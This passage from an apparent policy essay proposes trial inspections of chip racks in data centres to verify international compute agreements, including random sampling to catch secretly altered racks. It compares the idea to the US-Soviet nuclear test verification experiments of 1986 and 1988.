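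Voluntary visits would need little new law in the United States, because inspectors do not need a warrant if the owner consents. Export rules would still apply. A Chinese company would need its government's permission. Scientists from the two countries could also make the first visits. In 1986, when the American and Soviet governments could not agree on inspections, a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site.

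A trial at one site would produce the best evidence. The organisers could change 5% of the racks in a large hall without telling the inspectors which ones. As calculated earlier, a random check of 60 racks should find at least one changed rack about 95% of the time. If the inspectors ran the test ten times and missed the change in four of them, something would be wrong with the method or the inspectors, because chance alone would produce that result only about once in 1,000 such trials.

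The trial should also test political obstacles. Each rival could deliberately refuse an inspector, delay a visa or dispute a result to let the others see whether the procedures still worked. The trial could use older chips that run no customers' work, so neither government would risk much by taking part.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar with nuclear tests. American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Both governments wanted to know whether the other's methods could check compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. They used the results to write new inspection rules for the treaty, which the US Senate had never approved. In 1990 the Senate approved it 98 to 0. The Cold War was ending by then, so the experiment was only part of the reason.
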